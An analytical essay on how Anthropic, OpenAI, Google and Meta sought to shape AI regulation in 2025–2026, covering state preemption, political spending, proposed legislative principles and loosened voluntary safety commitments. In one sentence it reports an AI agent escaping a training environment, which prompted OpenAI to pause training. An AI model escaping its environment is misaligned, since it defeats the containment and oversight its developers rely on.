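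Anthropic and OpenAI differed more sharply over another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed in the spring of 2026. The bill would have protected developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company that wants every developer to be careful has good reason to keep them all liable. The bill would have protected Anthropic too, so its opposition is some of the better evidence that it wants more than a favourable image.

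### Whether Congress should override the states

In 2025 the companies' allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Abiri records that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May, and that the moratorium's supporters warned America would otherwise lose the race to China. Amodei criticized the moratorium in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July.

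The next serious proposal offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act, and reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's October draft followed the same general plan but did not include the power to set standards for evaluators.

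OpenAI had meanwhile moved the other way. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's policy of "reverse federalism", under which state laws serve as a bridge to an eventual national standard. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews, while states would lead on child safety, energy and education. By October, OpenAI was publicly supporting state laws after having asked for protection from them, while the company that had fought the moratorium was circulating a bill to override some of them.

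The reversal is only partial. OpenAI still wants national rules eventually, and Anthropic's draft explicitly preserved state laws on child safety. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas (Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval). This contradicts the leaked draft on the point that had drawn much of the criticism. If Anthropic publishes the revised bill, it will show whether the company has also changed what it asks of lawmakers.

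### Political money

Anthropic and OpenAI have rapidly increased their spending on federal lobbying, though the amounts are weak evidence of their motives. Anthropic's spending rose from $720,000 in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and OpenAI's rose from $1.76 million to about $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on much else besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025.

Election spending is more revealing because donors choose sides. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a committee supporting President Trump.

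In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. By then, Meta had committed $65 million to its own committees, which back candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections.

On this evidence, Anthropic spent in line with its own public statements, and Meta in line with Zuckerberg's. OpenAI's case is harder to judge because the money was Brockman's own, and a company doesn't control how its president spends his fortune. But a lawmaker deciding whether to believe OpenAI's support for the final RAISE Act could reasonably consider that its president had helped fund a campaign against the man who wrote it. Brockman made these donations before the attack on Hugging Face, so they are better evidence about his views in 2025 than about the proposal he signed with Altman in November 2026.

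Anthropic announced its $20 million gift on the same day it raised $30 billion from investors, so the gift was less than a tenth of one percent of the new money. A company could spend that much out of conviction, to gain influence over the next Congress, or to please its staff. Whom it funded is more informative than how much it gave, because a company seeking only lighter regulation would have had no reason to fund supporters of stricter rules.

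### Reading the November proposals

Amodei's five principles for legislation are a public request made after the leak. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.
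3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three would require little of Anthropic beyond what it already does or has offered to do. Karpf made the same complaint about the September plan. The government's power to block training is an exception.

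The fourth and fifth principles would burden developers more. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that trained such a model every 180 days and had to wait 75 days each time would leave its researchers without their best model for 42% of the year. The law could compare each model with the best in the industry, in which case mostly the leader would wait and its followers could catch up, or with the same developer's previous model, in which case everybody would wait. The first version would hurt Anthropic most and the second would better protect its lead, so the wording of this clause would reveal more than the principle does.

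The timing of the proposals makes them less informative. Stanton reports that Democrats, who have promised to make AI a priority, will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Amodei was therefore asking for more when his audience wanted it. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any law Congress passes. If Amodei expects that too, he risks less by asking. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to compromise, which would make the request riskier.

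OpenAI's two principles would require safeguards at each threshold and let the limits on AI's capabilities loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That is a sensible place to start, but nobody has yet said how good the monitoring must be.

The principles' cost to OpenAI is impossible to estimate without knowing the thresholds. Developers could also get around a limit based on perplexity, the proposed measure, because later training can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI says it has already borne "a real competitive cost" by pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, but the principles would not necessarily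 have required that pause.

OpenAI has been more specific about cybersecurity. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose security duties on developers, services that host models, businesses that deploy them and users. It promises proposals on pacing "soon". The duties on hosting services would cover companies that run other developers' open-weight models, so they could affect OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI. They might also be necessary, since an attacker can use any sufficiently capable model.

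Pielemeier and colleagues compared the policy statements of five companies up to early November. The table gives their findings for the four developers discussed here.

| Company | Whether government could stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, through a new agency | Detailed rules on independence, including random assignment of assessors |
| OpenAI | Does not say. An existing federal centre would do the testing | Required |
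| Google | No general power to block. Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual, at first checking only whether a company had followed its own process |
| Meta | No. It rejects review before release | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's position is the least settled. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked for "pre-deployment evaluation gates" in September, but these would do little if no one had the authority to stop a deployment.

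Meta offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, and argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make America lose its lead. Yet Zuckerberg has boasted of delaying Meta's Muse agent. These positions are consistent if he thinks an agent matters less to the national race than a frontier model, or if he mainly objects to someone else deciding when to delay.

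In October, the companies' willingness to let government stop a release roughly matched their places in the race. Anthropic asked for government to have the most power, and Meta asked for it to have the least. The second explanation predicts this pattern, but so does a simpler one, in which Anthropic attracted the people who worried most about AI and also happened to build the best models. Four companies are too few to distinguish between the two.

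### How companies influence the rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts' main concerns were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. They seem to worry less about what most of the public argument about capture assumes, which is that large developers want heavy rules that small ones cannot bear.

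Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, industry's influence over academic research in 10, and its management of information in 9. The media came up in 7, as did the deference that officials may show to prestigious companies. These counts measure how often experts mentioned each channel, not how much influence it had. But the leaked bill is a good example of the first two channels, since whoever supplies the first draft of a law decides what everyone else debates.

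In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in a more visible place, the public comments that American agencies usually have to invite before they issue a rule. Critics fear that companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the citations and help classify them, and checked samples by hand.

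Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for comment length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Every kind of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organisations made more than half of these self-citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

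That result rebuts only one charge, and only for public comments. The study covers businesses of every kind, not just the frontier developers, and it counts what they cited rather than whether officials did what they wanted. A company that can show a confidential bill to a congressional office has less need to win an argument in the public comments. The study is therefore consistent with the interviews, in which agenda-setting came first.

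### Promises kept and loosened

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Nine other companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments.

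OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would also have scored zero. Companies have a better excuse for silence about security than about their other commitments, but the promises gave outsiders no way to check whether the companies had kept them.

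A company that scores well on disclosure may still fail to keep its more expensive promises. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible never received close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Google had promised to publish safety reports on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first report weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental.

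Anthropic's most important promise, made in its 2023 safety framework, was to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A 2024 revision added that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection. Anthropic said that in that event it would admit the risk and press the government to regulate.

In February 2026 the company loosened the promise further. Under the new policy, which Axios quotes, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The exception now applies whenever Anthropic believes a rival is close, even if the rival is not reckless.

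Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no developer could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It offered regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals in place of the old promise. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the developers were to blame for the race because they had stalled regulation for years, when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

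Kaplan's reason closely matches the first explanation, in which a frightened developer will not hold back alone. Four months later, Anthropic asked for binding rules on everyone, as that explanation predicts. But a developer that cared only about profit would also drop a promise that looked likely to become expensive, and would give the same reason. The change is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's reliability than about its motives. The company rewrote its central safety promise within two and a half years, when competition tightened, and its rivals have to allow for that when they judge its newer promises.

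Under the new wording, the promise to delay would hardly have applied by October 2026 if Anthropic went by the public rankings, because its lead over OpenAI in them was so small. Its decision in November to postpone a training run therefore went beyond what its policy required. That counts in its favour, but because the extra caution was voluntary, the company can go back to the minimum whenever it likes.
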